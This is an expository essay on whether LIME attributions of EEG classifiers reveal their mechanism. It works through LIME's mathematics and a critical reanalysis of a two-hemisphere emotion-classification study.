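# Can LIME Explanations of an EEG Classifier Show How It Works? Brain Lateralisation as a Test Case

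## What would it take for an electrode map to show how a classifier works?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Researchers train neural networks to classify these recordings, for example by which hand a person is imagining moving or by the emotion associated with the recording. A trained network outputs a category but no reason for it, so researchers often run a second program that scores each electrode by how much it contributed to the output. A well-known example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of a recording. An electrode map plots these scores on an outline of the head.

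Some of these maps are lopsided, with higher scores on one side of the head. Neuroscientists also describe differences in how the two halves of the brain contribute to a function, known as hemispheric lateralisation. When a map matches such a difference, researchers often conclude that the network uses the brain process involved. Freire-Obregón, Dubiel and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Emotions in the Brain*, reason this way about a network that sorts EEG into six emotions. They call the patterns in their LIME scores "consistent with known neurophysiological phenomena" and describe their method as "exposing the internal reasoning of the classifier".

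They have plenty of company. Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence approaches for brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed 84 studies of systems that turn brain signals into commands. The most common reason for using an explanation method was to justify what the network had learned and check it against neurophysiology. (The reviewers sorted the motives by their own reading of each paper, so the ranking is a little soft.)

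### What the electrodes record

An EEG reading is the difference in voltage between one spot on the scalp and a reference site. According to Glomb, Cabral and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Models in Electroencephalography*, it comes mostly from synaptic activity in pyramidal neurons, which lie side by side in the cortex, so their electrical fields add up. Many of these neurons must be active at nearly the same time before an electrode can detect them. The field then spreads through the tissues of the head, an effect called volume conduction. Each electrode therefore picks up a mixture of signals, and the source of a strong signal may not lie under the electrode that recorded it. Finding the sources from scalp readings has no unique solution without added assumptions about the physics.

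Electrode names follow the 10–20 system, the clinical standard since 1958. Acharya, Hani and colleagues describe it in *Guidelines for Standard Electrode Position Nomenclature* as 21 electrodes placed at 10% or 20% of the distances between landmarks on the skull. Most letters refer to the lobe below the electrode: F for frontal, T for temporal, P for parietal and O for occipital. C refers to the central strip. *An EEG Database and Its Initial Benchmark Emotion Classification Performance* explains that odd numbers are on the left, even numbers are on the right, and z marks the midline. So C3 is on the left, C4 is at the matching position on the right, and Cz is between them at the top of the head.

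C3 and C4 matter most here because they lie roughly over the areas of motor cortex that control the hands. Each area controls the contralateral hand (on the opposite side of the body). However, Scrivener and Reader (2022), in *Variability of EEG electrode positions and their underlying brain regions*, cite an earlier study of 17 people in which these two electrodes lay over the precentral gyrus, the fold that holds the primary motor cortex, in only 13% of cases.

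### From a recording to a map

A classifier takes one stretch of recording, called a trial, and returns a score for each category. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* (Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which people imagined moving their left or right hand while 27 electrodes each recorded 512 voltages a second, or 55,296 voltages in four seconds. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its scores agree with the known labels, and the experimenters then measure its accuracy on trials they had kept aside. Because ordinary training optimises only for correct labels, the classifier can use any regularity in the voltages that separates left-hand from right-hand trials, even one unrelated to the imagined movement.

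An attribution is an explanation method's numerical estimate of how much one part of the input contributed to the output. To make a map, Freire-Obregón and colleagues average LIME's attributions over frequency to get one number per electrode, then pool the results over many trials. This discards information that a neuroscientist would want, because imagined movement shows up as a change of power in particular rhythms, which Trocellier and colleagues place at 7–13 Hz and 15–30 Hz. Once the attributions are averaged over frequency, a high number at electrode C3 could reflect those rhythms or anything else that reaches C3.

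### Four links

Take a classifier of imagined hand movements, and suppose that LIME gives its highest scores to C3 on right-hand trials and to C4 on left-hand trials. The conclusion that the network detects motor cortex activity opposite the imagined hand needs four things to be true:

1. The surrogate link: near the trial in question, the outputs of LIME's simple model match the classifier's.
2. The dependence link: the classifier's output depends on the signals at C3 and C4.
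3. The mechanism link: inside, the network computes what the researcher supposes, for instance the power of a motor rhythm on each side, followed by a comparison.
4. The brain link: the part of the signal at C3 and C4 that drives the output comes from motor cortex during imagined movement.

LIME's simple model, the local surrogate, is usually a weighted sum with one weight per input. It can't match the classifier wherever the classifier behaves unlike any weighted sum. For example, if the output changes only when the signals at C3 and C4 drop together, no pair of separate weights can reproduce that. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, accept that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the instance being explained. They point out that one can measure how well the surrogate fits, called its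 fidelity, and show this to the user.

Even a well-fitting surrogate leaves open whether the classifier depends on the electrodes the map highlights, because the surrogate is fitted only to altered copies of the recordings. Those copies may not resemble any EEG a person would produce, so the classifier's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real recordings. Pooling the explanations across trials makes this worse, because C3 can score high on average even if the classifier relied on other electrodes in many of the trials.

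Saying that a classifier "depends on" an electrode can mean that the electrode is enough for the prediction or that the prediction needs it. A classifier might, for example, give "right hand" a probability of 0.9 whenever a motor rhythm drops at C3 or at its neighbour C1, and 0.5 when it drops at neither. Suppose it drops at both on some trial, and the explanation lists only C3. If we keep C3 and blank out everything else, the probability stays at 0.9, so the explanation does perfectly on a test called sufficiency. If we instead blank out only C3, the probability is still 0.9 because of C1, so the explanation scores zero on a test called comprehensiveness, where a larger drop earns a higher score. Such duplication is probably common in EEG, because volume conduction spreads the same field to neighbouring electrodes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria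 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the two tests can rank a pair of explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. On their account, choosing between tests means deciding what the explanation claims about the model, and that choice needs its own justification.

An electrode map doesn't show how a classifier works if a different computation could produce the same outputs. One network might subtract the power at C3 from the power at C4, while another might compare each trial with stored patterns that happen to share the asymmetry. If both networks give the same outputs for every altered copy of a trial, LIME will produce the same map for both.

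Even if LIME describes the network perfectly, the electrode map may not show the brain activity involved in imagining a movement. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Interpretable and Robust AI in EEG Systems* that a classifier of imagined movement may pick up noise from involuntary muscle movements. It could also pick up the brain's response to the experiment's cues. In the 27-electrode dataset, a red arrow points left or right for 1.25 seconds to show which hand the person should imagine moving. The brain's response to the arrow can therefore differ between the two categories, and a network could sort the trials by that response, which is brain activity but doesn't come from imagining the movement.

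The conclusion depends on all four links holding. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent (both assumptions are only for illustration), there would be about a 41% chance that all four hold.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language-processing software, separates two qualities of explanations that authors often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right.

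Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for a prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking explanations accompany correct answers, yet the highlights have no connection to how the model produced its prediction. The EEG equivalent would be a program that draws a textbook motor map whenever the classifier is right.

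They conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of an explanation's quality nor human-provided correct answers, since both bring in expectations about what the model should do. The textbook pattern of lateralisation is one such expectation, so by their standard a match between an electrode map and neurophysiology is evidence of plausibility. Some of the EEG literature defines interpretability in a way that confuses plausibility with faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues, for example, take it to mean that a model's internal logic and workings "conform to physiological principles". A network that relied on eye blinks would fail that definition even if an explanation accurately showed that it did so.

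*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness, and the distinction matches the one between the dependence link and the mechanism link. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. Let xᵢ be the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) at layer i, and let sᵢ be the activations that the explanation predicts for that layer. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a given set of data to the extent that each sᵢ is close to xᵢ.

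A LIME surrogate goes from electrodes to output in a single weighted sum, with no intermediate steps, so there is no sᵢ to compare with xᵢ. Even if it matched the classifier's outputs perfectly, the classifier's mechanism would still be unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues did not claim that LIME reveals mechanism. They ask an explanation to match "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted", and they treat the model as a black box. Methods that explain a model after training typically aim for this kind of behavioural faithfulness, according to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026).

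Inferring a classifier's mechanism from its behaviour requires a further premise. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work they surveyed relies on what they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They leave its validity for others to discuss. If it were true, an explanation whose outputs matched the classifier's closely enough would also show how the classifier works. But it seems false, since two programs can put the same list in the same order by quite different procedures. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that complete faithfulness is close to unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and they would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a given task or region of inputs.

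Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate classifier would not show that the classifier works as the phenomenon does. Accuracy measures how well the classifier's predictions match outcomes in the world, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the classifier. Neither measures how the phenomenon is organised, so that information has to come from elsewhere, such as independent theory or interventions on the phenomenon.

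Oh and Jin mainly have in mind scientists who use a model to learn about the world. The EEG argument partly does the reverse, using known facts about the brain to support conclusions about the network, but their point still applies. "The network uses the brain process" might mean only that the network's output depends on voltages that motor cortex produces, which evidence for the dependence and brain links could establish. It might also mean that the network's computation resembles the brain's, which is a much stronger claim. A network that applied one threshold to the signal at C3 could depend on those voltages, but its computation would bear little resemblance to motor cortex's.

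### Why left and right make an attractive test

It still makes sense to compare electrode maps with neurophysiology. Trocellier and colleagues consider such comparisons essential as a guard against networks that reach high accuracy using irrelevant signals, and lateralisation is one of the better patterns to compare against.

The main advantage of lateralisation as a test is that researchers can write down what they expect before they train anything. *Multiclass Classification Based on Combined Motor Imageries* does so, predicting activity around C4 for imagined movement of the left hand, around C3 for the right hand and around Cz for the feet. Otherwise, someone who knows the neuroscience can find an account that fits almost any bright spot on a map of 21 electrodes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns explanations of language models, requires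 that a check be able to refute an explanation as well as support it. The hand prediction meets that requirement, at least for the account as a whole. If C4 received the highest scores on right-hand trials, that would count against the account based on contralateral motor cortex.

The symmetry of the head also helps. C3 and C4 occupy matching positions, so a disturbance that reaches both sides equally should favour neither, and switching the imagined hand should move the highlighted area to the other side of the map.

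However, a failed test does not show which link broke. A map that highlights the wrong side could come from a poor surrogate, or from a good surrogate of a network that follows the arrow. A passed test is limited too, because, as Oh and Jin note, checking an explanation against outside knowledge confirms it only if we assume that the model already tracks the phenomenon. The test also depends on how specific the expectation is. For hands, we expect a particular electrode on a particular side, but expectations for emotions can be much vaguer. The abstract of Freire-Obregón and colleagues gives "frontal lateralization in joy" as an example of a known phenomenon without saying which side should dominate. A prediction of some asymmetry at the front of the head excludes far fewer maps than a prediction of C3.

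## How does LIME give each electrode a score?

An electrode's LIME score is a regression coefficient. C3's score, for example, is the coefficient for C3 in the weighted sum that LIME fits to the classifier's outputs. The score depends on the classifier, but also on how the program alters the copies and how much each copy counts in the fit.

### The algorithm

Suppose a trial has 21 electrodes and we want to explain the classifier's probability of "right hand". The procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues then has six steps:

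1. Pick the interpretable features, meaning parts of the input that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are patches of similar pixels. Here each electrode's signal is one feature.
2. Draw altered copies of the trial. A row of 21 ones and zeros describes each copy, with 1 for an electrode kept and 0 for an electrode removed.
3. Turn each row back into a recording, with some substitute signal where an electrode is missing, and run the classifier on it.
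4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original trial.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the ones and zeros to the classifier's outputs, with a penalty that keeps the sum simple.
6. Read off the coefficients. A positive coefficient for C3 means that, in the fitted sum, keeping C3 raises the probability of "right hand".

In symbols, the explanation ξ(x) of a trial x is the solution of a minimisation:

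ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

Here f is the classifier, and f(z) is the probability it gives to z, an altered copy of the recorded trial x. z′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes z. G is the set of candidate simple models, and g is one of them. For a linear surrogate, g(z′) is a constant plus the coefficients of the electrodes that z′ keeps. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and x grows, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. L is the sum of the weighted squared errors over all copies, Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity, and argmin picks the g with the smallest L + Ω(g).

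In the original method, Ω allows at most K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so the program first selects K features with the lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits those K by least squares. An electrode can therefore score exactly zero just because K others did better. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that the default image software instead uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any. With 1,000 copies and about 100 features, the shrinkage barely matters.

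The default neighbourhood is also wider than the word "local" suggests. In the image version, a coin flip decides whether each feature stays, and a copy's weight depends only on the share of features removed. With 21 electrodes, only 22 of the 2,097,152 possible rows remove one electrode or none, so a batch of 1,000 copies has roughly a 1% chance of including any of them. A typical copy lacks ten or eleven electrodes, and under the default weights it still counts about half as much as the intact trial. An explanation made this way mostly describes how the classifier behaves when half the head is missing. (Ribeiro and colleagues' original scheme also draws the number of features to keep at random, which produces near copies more often.)

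The ones and zeros can't explain some kinds of model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro", a choice that doesn't depend on which patches are present. LIME would probably have the same difficulty with a classifier that responded to a slowing of rhythms over the whole scalp.

### What can "removed" mean?

Ribeiro and colleagues replaced image patches with grey, but an electrode has no obvious equivalent. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) make the choice of substitute explicit by including a reference value r in the formula, so that each copy equals the trial where z′ is 1 and r where z′ is 0. For an electrode, r could be a flat line at zero, an average over training trials, or the same electrode's signal from another trial.

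Replacing an electrode's signal with a flat line is easy, but a working electrode never records one, and a classifier that relies on a drop in a motor rhythm may treat it as the largest possible drop. Averaging raw voltages over many trials often gives a nearly flat line too, because rhythms that are out of step cancel, whereas averaging their power gives a typical level. A signal from another trial is realistic by itself but doesn't match the signals at neighbouring electrodes, which normally pick up much of the same field. *STF-KernelSHAP* (Pérez-Rosero, Lopez-Boscan and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about altered EEG in general. Its method removes whole blocks, each covering one electrode in one time window and frequency band, and then converts the result back into voltages.

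The substitute can even change the sign of a score. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that if the classifier is a weighted sum of its inputs, the LIME coefficient of a single input is its weight times the difference between its value and the substitute. For example, suppose a classifier's score for "right hand" falls by 0.05 for each unit of rhythm power at C3, and the power is 4 on one trial but averages 10 over trials. With zero as the substitute, C3's coefficient is −0.05 × (4 − 0) = −0.20, so C3 seems to count against "right hand". With the average as the substitute, it is −0.05 × (4 − 10) = +0.30, so C3 seems to count in favour. The classifier and the trial are the same, but the first coefficient compares the trial with zero power and the second with average power.

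When the inputs are a table of numbers, such as the rhythm power at each electrode, LIME by default draws new values instead of removing anything. As Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the program divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. For every copy, it picks one bin per feature at random, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The surrogate receives a 1 if the new value lies in the same bin as the trial's value and a 0 if it doesn't. C3's coefficient then reflects whether the power at C3 stays in the trial's bin, rather than whether C3 is present.

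The program draws each feature independently, so a copy can pair high power at C3 with low power at its neighbour C1 even if the two always rise and fall together. Two trials whose values fall in the same bin for every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the classifier gives them different outputs. The neighbourhood is again wide, since a copy that differs from the trial in every feature keeps 51% of the weight of an identical one under the default setting that Garreau and von Luxburg report.

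A researcher can also skip the bins and add noise to the numbers. The coefficient is then a slope, the change in output per unit of input. For the classifier above, it would be −0.05 on every trial. An on/off coefficient depends on both that slope and how far the trial's value is from the substitute.

### A worked example with C3 and C4

In this example, C3 and C4 are the only two features. The table shows the classifier's output for each combination and the fitted surrogate's predictions under two choices of weights.

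| C3 | C4 | Classifier | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, (0,0) almost ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, each electrode's coefficient is the classifier's average output for copies with that electrode minus its average output for copies without it. For C3, both averages are 0.55, so C3 scores 0. For C4, the averages are 0.75 and 0.35, so C4 scores 0.40. R-squared, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, is 0.94.

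Yet the classifier does use C3. Removing it lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.70 when C4 is present, and raises the output from 0.30 to 0.40 when C4 is absent. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. A weighted sum has only one weight for C3, which here is the average of +0.10 and −0.10, or zero. R-squared is high even though the weighted sum misses the interaction, because C4 accounts for most of the variation.

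As the weight of the copy with neither electrode shrinks towards zero, the surrogate comes to fit the other three copies exactly, and its coefficients approach 0.10 for C3 and 0.50 for C4. These are the drops in the classifier's output when each electrode alone is removed from the intact trial. However, the surrogate then predicts 0.20 for the copy with neither electrode, where the classifier gives 0.40. An intermediate weighting, which halves a copy's weight for each electrode removed, gives 0.03 for C3 and 0.43 for C4. I wouldn't call any of these the true score of C3, since each summarises the classifier over a different set of recordings, so a reader needs to know the neighbourhood width to interpret a score.

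The neighbourhood's width matters just as much when electrodes duplicate each other. The earlier classifier gives "right hand" a probability of 0.9 if a rhythm drops at C3 or at C1, and 0.5 if it drops at neither. If removing an electrode erases its drop, each electrode scores 0.20 with equal weights. In a narrow neighbourhood both score 0, because removing either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9.

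The opposite case is a classifier that needs several electrodes at once. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that, for wide neighbourhoods, if a detector outputs 1 only when p features are all intact, LIME gives each of those features a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). With five electrodes, each coefficient is about 0.06, even though removing any one electrode changes the output from 1 to 0.

KernelSHAP, a related method, fits the same kind of weighted sum but weights the copies so that the coefficients equal Shapley values (*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) gives the derivation). A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders of adding the features one at a time. KernelSHAP gives more weight to copies that keep very few or very many features, whereas LIME gives little weight to those that keep few, as *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box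 Models?* (2021) points out. For C3 and C4 above, the Shapley values are 0 and 0.40, the same as LIME's coefficients when all copies have equal weight.

### When the classifier is linear

A linear classifier has no interactions, so it makes a fair minimum test: does LIME recover the weights? Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the answer for a slightly simplified version of tabular LIME, with bell-shaped data and no penalty. Let the classifier be f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b. As the number of copies grows, the coefficient of feature j settles at

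βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / ( αⱼ(1 − αⱼ) )

Neither αⱼ nor θⱼ depends on the classifier. When weighted by closeness, the copies' values for feature j form a bell curve. αⱼ is the share of the area under this curve that falls inside the trial's own bin, and θⱼ is proportional to the difference between the curve's heights at the bin's upper and lower edges.

Each LIME coefficient is proportional to the classifier's own weight aⱼ, so a feature that the classifier ignores gets zero. But the factor of proportionality differs between features. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's examples, the classifier is 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores eight other features. LIME finds the right two features with the right signs, but their coefficients are about 11.4 and −4.1, although the weights are equal in size. They advise against reading much into the magnitudes. This is a problem for studying lateralisation, because LIME could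 give C3 and C4 unequal scores on a trial even if the classifier weighs them equally, merely because their values sit differently within their bins.

A feature that matters can also get a coefficient of zero. This happens when the curve is equally high at both edges of the bin, because θⱼ is then zero, however large aⱼ is. In the same example, narrowing the neighbourhood from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation but not the first.

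Garreau and von Luxburg analyse tabular LIME's default settings, which give a simpler formula for linear classifiers. The coefficient is the classifier's weight times the gap between the average value in the trial's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. The neighbourhood width no longer affects the coefficient, but the number of bins can distort it. Take a feature spread evenly from −10 to 10, and a trial with the value 1. With four bins, the trial's bin averages 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the weight. With five bins, the trial's bin runs from −2 to 2, both averages are zero, and the coefficient is zero whatever the weight. When they ran LIME on a linear classifier with ten evenly spread features, going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

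For non-linear classifiers the width matters again. In a model trained on wine measurements, one coefficient changed sign as they varied it.

### From scores to a head map

Many EEG classifiers receive each trial as a grid of power values, one for each electrode and frequency bin. LIME can then give every cell of the grid a score, for every trial. To draw a head map, researchers have to reduce all this to one number per electrode, and the order in which they average and take absolute values changes the result. Here are invented scores for a single trial, where those at O1, at the back of the head, are nothing but sampling noise:

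| Electrode | 10 Hz | 20 Hz | Average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C4 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| O1 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The plain average ranks C4 as the most important electrode and gives C3 a score of zero, even though C3 had the largest scores before averaging. Taking absolute values first restores C3, but it ranks O1 above C4 because noise no longer cancels. It also removes direction, so an electrode that counts strongly against "right hand" looks the same as one that counts strongly for it. Taking the absolute value after averaging would not help, because C3's average is already zero.

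Averaging over trials brings the same problem, and the result also depends on which output the researcher explains. Suppose C3 scores +0.20 for "right hand" on right-hand trials and −0.20 for "right hand" on left-hand trials. The average over equal numbers of both is zero. With two categories, the probabilities add up to 1, so the score for "left hand" is the score for "right hand" with its sign reversed. If the researcher instead explains whichever hand the classifier correctly predicted, C3 scores +0.20 on both kinds of trial, and the average is 0.20.

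Ribeiro and colleagues instead use pooled scores to choose a small, varied set of individual explanations for a person to read. For text, they compute a feature's overall importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute coefficients across explanations. The individual explanations still include each coefficient's sign.

A recent method called averagedLIME pools the explanations directly. Rejer, Gago and Marozas (2026), in *Aggregating XAI-Based Explanations*, used it on a network that separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. The network's input was the power at 19 electrodes in 53 frequency bins. Each electrode and bin formed one feature, which makes 1,007 features, and LIME used 2,000 altered copies per trial. That is only about two copies per coefficient, and the maps of single trials varied a great deal. The method combines them separately for each class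 c:

G_c(u, v) = Σ pᵢLᵢ(u, v) / Σ pᵢ

Here Lᵢ(u, v) is the score at position (u, v) of the grid on trial i, pᵢ is the probability that the network gave to that trial's own class, and the sums run over all trials of the class. Trials with a higher pᵢ count for more, but opposite signs still cancel. For example, a score of +0.30 with a probability of 0.9 and a score of −0.30 with a probability of 0.6 have a weighted average of 0.06. A trial that the network gets badly wrong, with a probability of 0.1, has a ninth of the weight of one at 0.9, so the map shows less of what drives the network's mistakes than of what drives its successes.

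Rejer and colleagues argue that such averaging suits EEG better than photographs, because electrodes stay in the same place from trial to trial, while objects appear in different places in different photographs. Their averages were more stable than the single maps, though they shifted when the team changed the size of the patches. Unlike a head map, averagedLIME keeps the frequencies separate, so a positive score at 10 Hz can't cancel a negative one at 20 Hz. The highest scores often fell where power was relatively low, so a bright spot on these maps doesn't necessarily mean strong brain activity.

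## What did the two-hemisphere emotion study find?

The network that Freire-Obregón and colleagues explained with LIME gets the emotion wrong on most trials. Its designers measured an accuracy of 28.9% on validation trials and 22.78% on a hidden test set (Freire-Obregón, Hernández-Sosa and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Bi-Hemispheric Emotion Mapping through EEG*). Guessing among the six emotions would be right 16.7% of the time.

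The 2025 study maps the network's LIME scores and concludes that left-side electrodes matter more for sadness and fear, and right-side electrodes for joy, anger and disgust. The team says this demonstrates that networks trained on EEG can "capture meaningful spatial and lateralized patterns associated with emotional processing". Most of the arithmetic below appears in neither paper. It is a reanalysis based on their published figures, formulas and electrode lists.

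### The recordings and the network

The recordings come from EmoNeuroDB, a dataset that Dubiel, Kaminska and colleagues (2024) presented in *Brain Responses to Emotional Avatars Challenge*, along with the results of a competition to classify its recordings. In virtual reality, 40 participants watched an avatar display joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust or surprise and imitated its facial expression. Each participant did this three times per emotion, for a total of 18 trials of about 15 seconds each.

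Twenty people supplied the 360 training trials and ten supplied the 180 validation trials. The organisers withheld the labels for the other ten people's 180 trials. Both accuracy figures therefore come from people whose recordings the network had not trained on. The labels record which face a participant was told to copy, which may not match what the participant felt. Copying a face also moves facial muscles, which produce their own electrical signals.

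Each electrode took about 300 readings a second. The team first re-referenced every signal by subtracting the average of A1 and A2, the electrodes at the mastoids (the bony bumps behind the ears). They then filtered out frequencies below 1 Hz and above 50 Hz. Finally, they applied a Fourier transform, which turns a stretch of voltages into a spectrum showing the signal's strength at each frequency.

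The network has two branches with the same layout but separate weights. The left branch receives the spectra of eight electrodes on the left of the head, and the right branch receives those of the eight matching electrodes on the right. Each branch also receives the midline electrodes Fz and Cz, and the mastoid electrode from its own side. Inside each branch, a convolutional layer detects local patterns in the spectra. An LSTM (long short-term memory) layer processes the result as a sequence, carrying information from one step to the next. The branches stay separate until the last two layers, which combine their outputs into six probabilities.

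The two branches are not fully separate, because the re-referenced signals in the left branch include half of the right mastoid's voltage with its sign reversed. The spectrum of a whole trial has no time axis, so an LSTM that processes it must be stepping through frequencies or electrodes, although the 2025 study describes the LSTM as learning how the EEG changes over time.

LIME takes a single list of numbers as input, so the team joined the spectra from both branches into one list and wrote a function that splits it again before each query to the network. They used 5,000 altered copies per trial and scored every feature for the emotion the network had predicted. They then averaged the scores over frequency and pooled the validation trials.

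### How far above chance?

The validation score of 28.9% is 52 correct answers out of 180, and the test score of 22.78% is 41 out of 180. Guessing would give 30 on average, with a standard deviation of √(180 × 1/6 × 5/6) = 5 if the trials were independent. On that assumption, the validation score is 4.4 standard deviations above chance and the test score is 2.2 above. Guessing would match or beat the test score about 2% of the time.

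Treating the answers as independent is generous, though. If the network always gave the same answer to one person's three repetitions of an emotion, there would be only 60 independent guesses. The standard deviation would rise to 8.7, and 41 correct answers would be only 1.3 standard deviations above chance. The true figure is probably between this one and the one that assumes independence.

The validation score is also less reliable because the designers used the same trials to compare versions of the network. They compared one branch with two, and trained separately on each eighth of the recording. Picking the best of several scores inflates the result. If eight networks guessed independently, the best would average about 37 correct. That is still far below 52, but the hidden test set is the better guide to how well the network works.

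The 2025 study presents the network's performance as support for building hemispheric specialisation into the design. On the validation set, the single-branch version classified 42 trials correctly (23.3%), ten fewer than the two-branch version. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 8 trials, though the real figure could be smaller because both networks saw the same trials. The ten-trial gain is weak evidence that separating the hemispheres helps.

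Other entrants also found the task hard. Sookha, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectro-Statistical Approach for Emotion Identification from EEG Signals*, combined a neural network with simpler statistical classifiers and reached 24% accuracy on the hidden test set. Their accuracy for disgust fell from 33% on the validation set to 3% (one trial in 30) on the test set. A pattern that identifies an emotion in one group of ten people may therefore fail almost completely in another group of ten.

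The 2025 study reports the 22.78% as a validation accuracy, but the 2024 paper gives it for the hidden test set. The 2025 study also describes the network's recognition of anger as strong, at 33.33%, which is probably a test-set figure too. This matters because the LIME maps come from the validation set, where the 2024 results put accuracy for anger at 13.3%. That is 4 of 30 trials, one fewer than guessing would get on average. The team may also have retrained the network for the 2025 study, since they describe the training settings again. If so, the validation accuracy of the network they explained is unknown.

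### What the maps show

The maps colour each electrode by its average score, with red for 0.75 and above. For joy, F8, F4 and T4 on the right all score above 0.9. For anger, the highest right-hand scores are at T6, P4 and O2, towards the back of the head. For sadness, Fp1, F3, T5, O1 and Fz in the left branch all score above 0.8.

These numbers almost certainly aren't plain averages of LIME coefficients. If an electrode had 100 frequency bins whose coefficients averaged 0.9, altering all of them would change the surrogate's output by 90, but a probability can't change by more than 1. The team must have rescaled the scores or counted something else, such as the share of trials on which an electrode passed a threshold.

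They don't describe this step, and it could determine which side looks dominant. If they divided every score by the largest one in the same hemisphere, the top electrode on each side would score 1, even if the raw scores on the right were ten times those on the left.

The written account of the sides also varies from one part of the 2025 paper to another:

| Emotion | Side in the conclusions | Descriptions elsewhere in the paper |
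|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Left | Strong left frontal and occipital scores |
| Fear | Left | Fp2 and F8, on the right, especially important; possible right-hemisphere dominance |
| Joy | Right | Balanced processing by both hemispheres |
| Anger | Right | Strong right temporal and parietal scores |
| Disgust | Right | More balanced in the maps; more lateralised in the correlations |
| Surprise | None given | Left-dominant in the maps; Fp2 and F8 especially important; balanced in the correlations |

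Some of these differences arise because the two measures, average scores and correlations between matching electrodes, need not agree. But the descriptions of fear are hard to reconcile. The conclusions place fear in the left hemisphere, while the discussion of correlations links it to the right-hemisphere dominance that other researchers report for threats. If either side can count as agreement with neuroscience, the comparison is unlikely to fail, whichever theory of emotion is right.

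### Explaining a wrong answer

A LIME explanation can be faithful to the network even when the network's answer is wrong. If the network outputs "sadness" while a person copies an angry face, LIME can still estimate which electrodes raised the probability of sadness. Those electrodes show what the network treats as sadness, but they can't show how the brain handles sadness, because the person wasn't copying a sad face.

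Some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. As a crude model, suppose the network recognises the emotion in some validation trials and guesses on the rest. To get 52 correct, it would have to recognise about 26 trials and guess right on another 26 of the remaining 154. Only about one explanation in seven would then concern a trial where the network had detected anything about the emotion. This fraction is only illustrative, because the strength of a real network's evidence varies by degree across trials.

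A map for "anger" could average the trials on which people copied an angry face, or the trials on which the network predicted anger. For the correlations, the team used trials "labeled with the same emotion", which suggests the true label. They don't specify the grouping for the head maps. The confusion matrix in the 2024 paper, which cross-tabulates true and predicted emotions, shows how much this matters. Converted from percentages to trials, with 30 true trials per emotion, it gives:

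| Emotion | Correct, of 30 | Most frequent prediction on these 30 trials | All trials with this prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4 | Sadness (9) | 30 |
| Disgust | 8 | Joy (10) | 21 |
| Fear | 10 | Fear (10) | 26 |
| Joy | 16 | Joy (16) | 48 |
| Sadness | 12 | Sadness (12) | 43 |
| Surprise | 2 | Fear and sadness (7 each) | 12 |

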